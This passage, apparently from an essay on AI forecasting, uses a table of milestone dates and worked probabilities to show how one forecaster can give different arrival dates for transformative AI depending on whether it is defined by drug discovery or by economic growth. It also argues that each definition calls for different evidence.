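| What AI must be able to do | Choose drug targets far better than people can | Do 60% of all paid tasks, including physical ones |
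| When she expects this | 2028 | 2050 |
| What has to follow | 1 year of laboratory work, 8 of trials and review, 5 for doctors to adopt the drugs | 10 years to build enough robots and power stations |
| Date of the milestone | 2042 | 2060 |

If someone asks her when transformative AI will arrive, she can honestly answer 2042 or 2060, depending on the definition. She might also, without contradiction, give medicine a 60% chance of meeting its milestone by 2045 and growth only a 10% chance. She would get the 10% by multiplying a 15% chance of general automation by then by a two-thirds chance that such automation would push growth above 30%.

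The dates could also come in the opposite order. Another forecaster might agree about medicine but expect capable general-purpose robots by 2032 and 30% growth by 2035. New drugs would still be in trials when growth reached 30%, unless the extra wealth and automation made the trials much faster.

A forecaster should use different evidence to predict when AI will revolutionize medicine and when it will speed up GDP growth. If half of the next hundred AI-designed drugs passed Phase 2 trials, she should expect the medical revolution sooner, but she would have little reason to change her date for faster growth. A cheap robot that could rewire an old house should bring her growth date forward, even if it were no use in scientific research.
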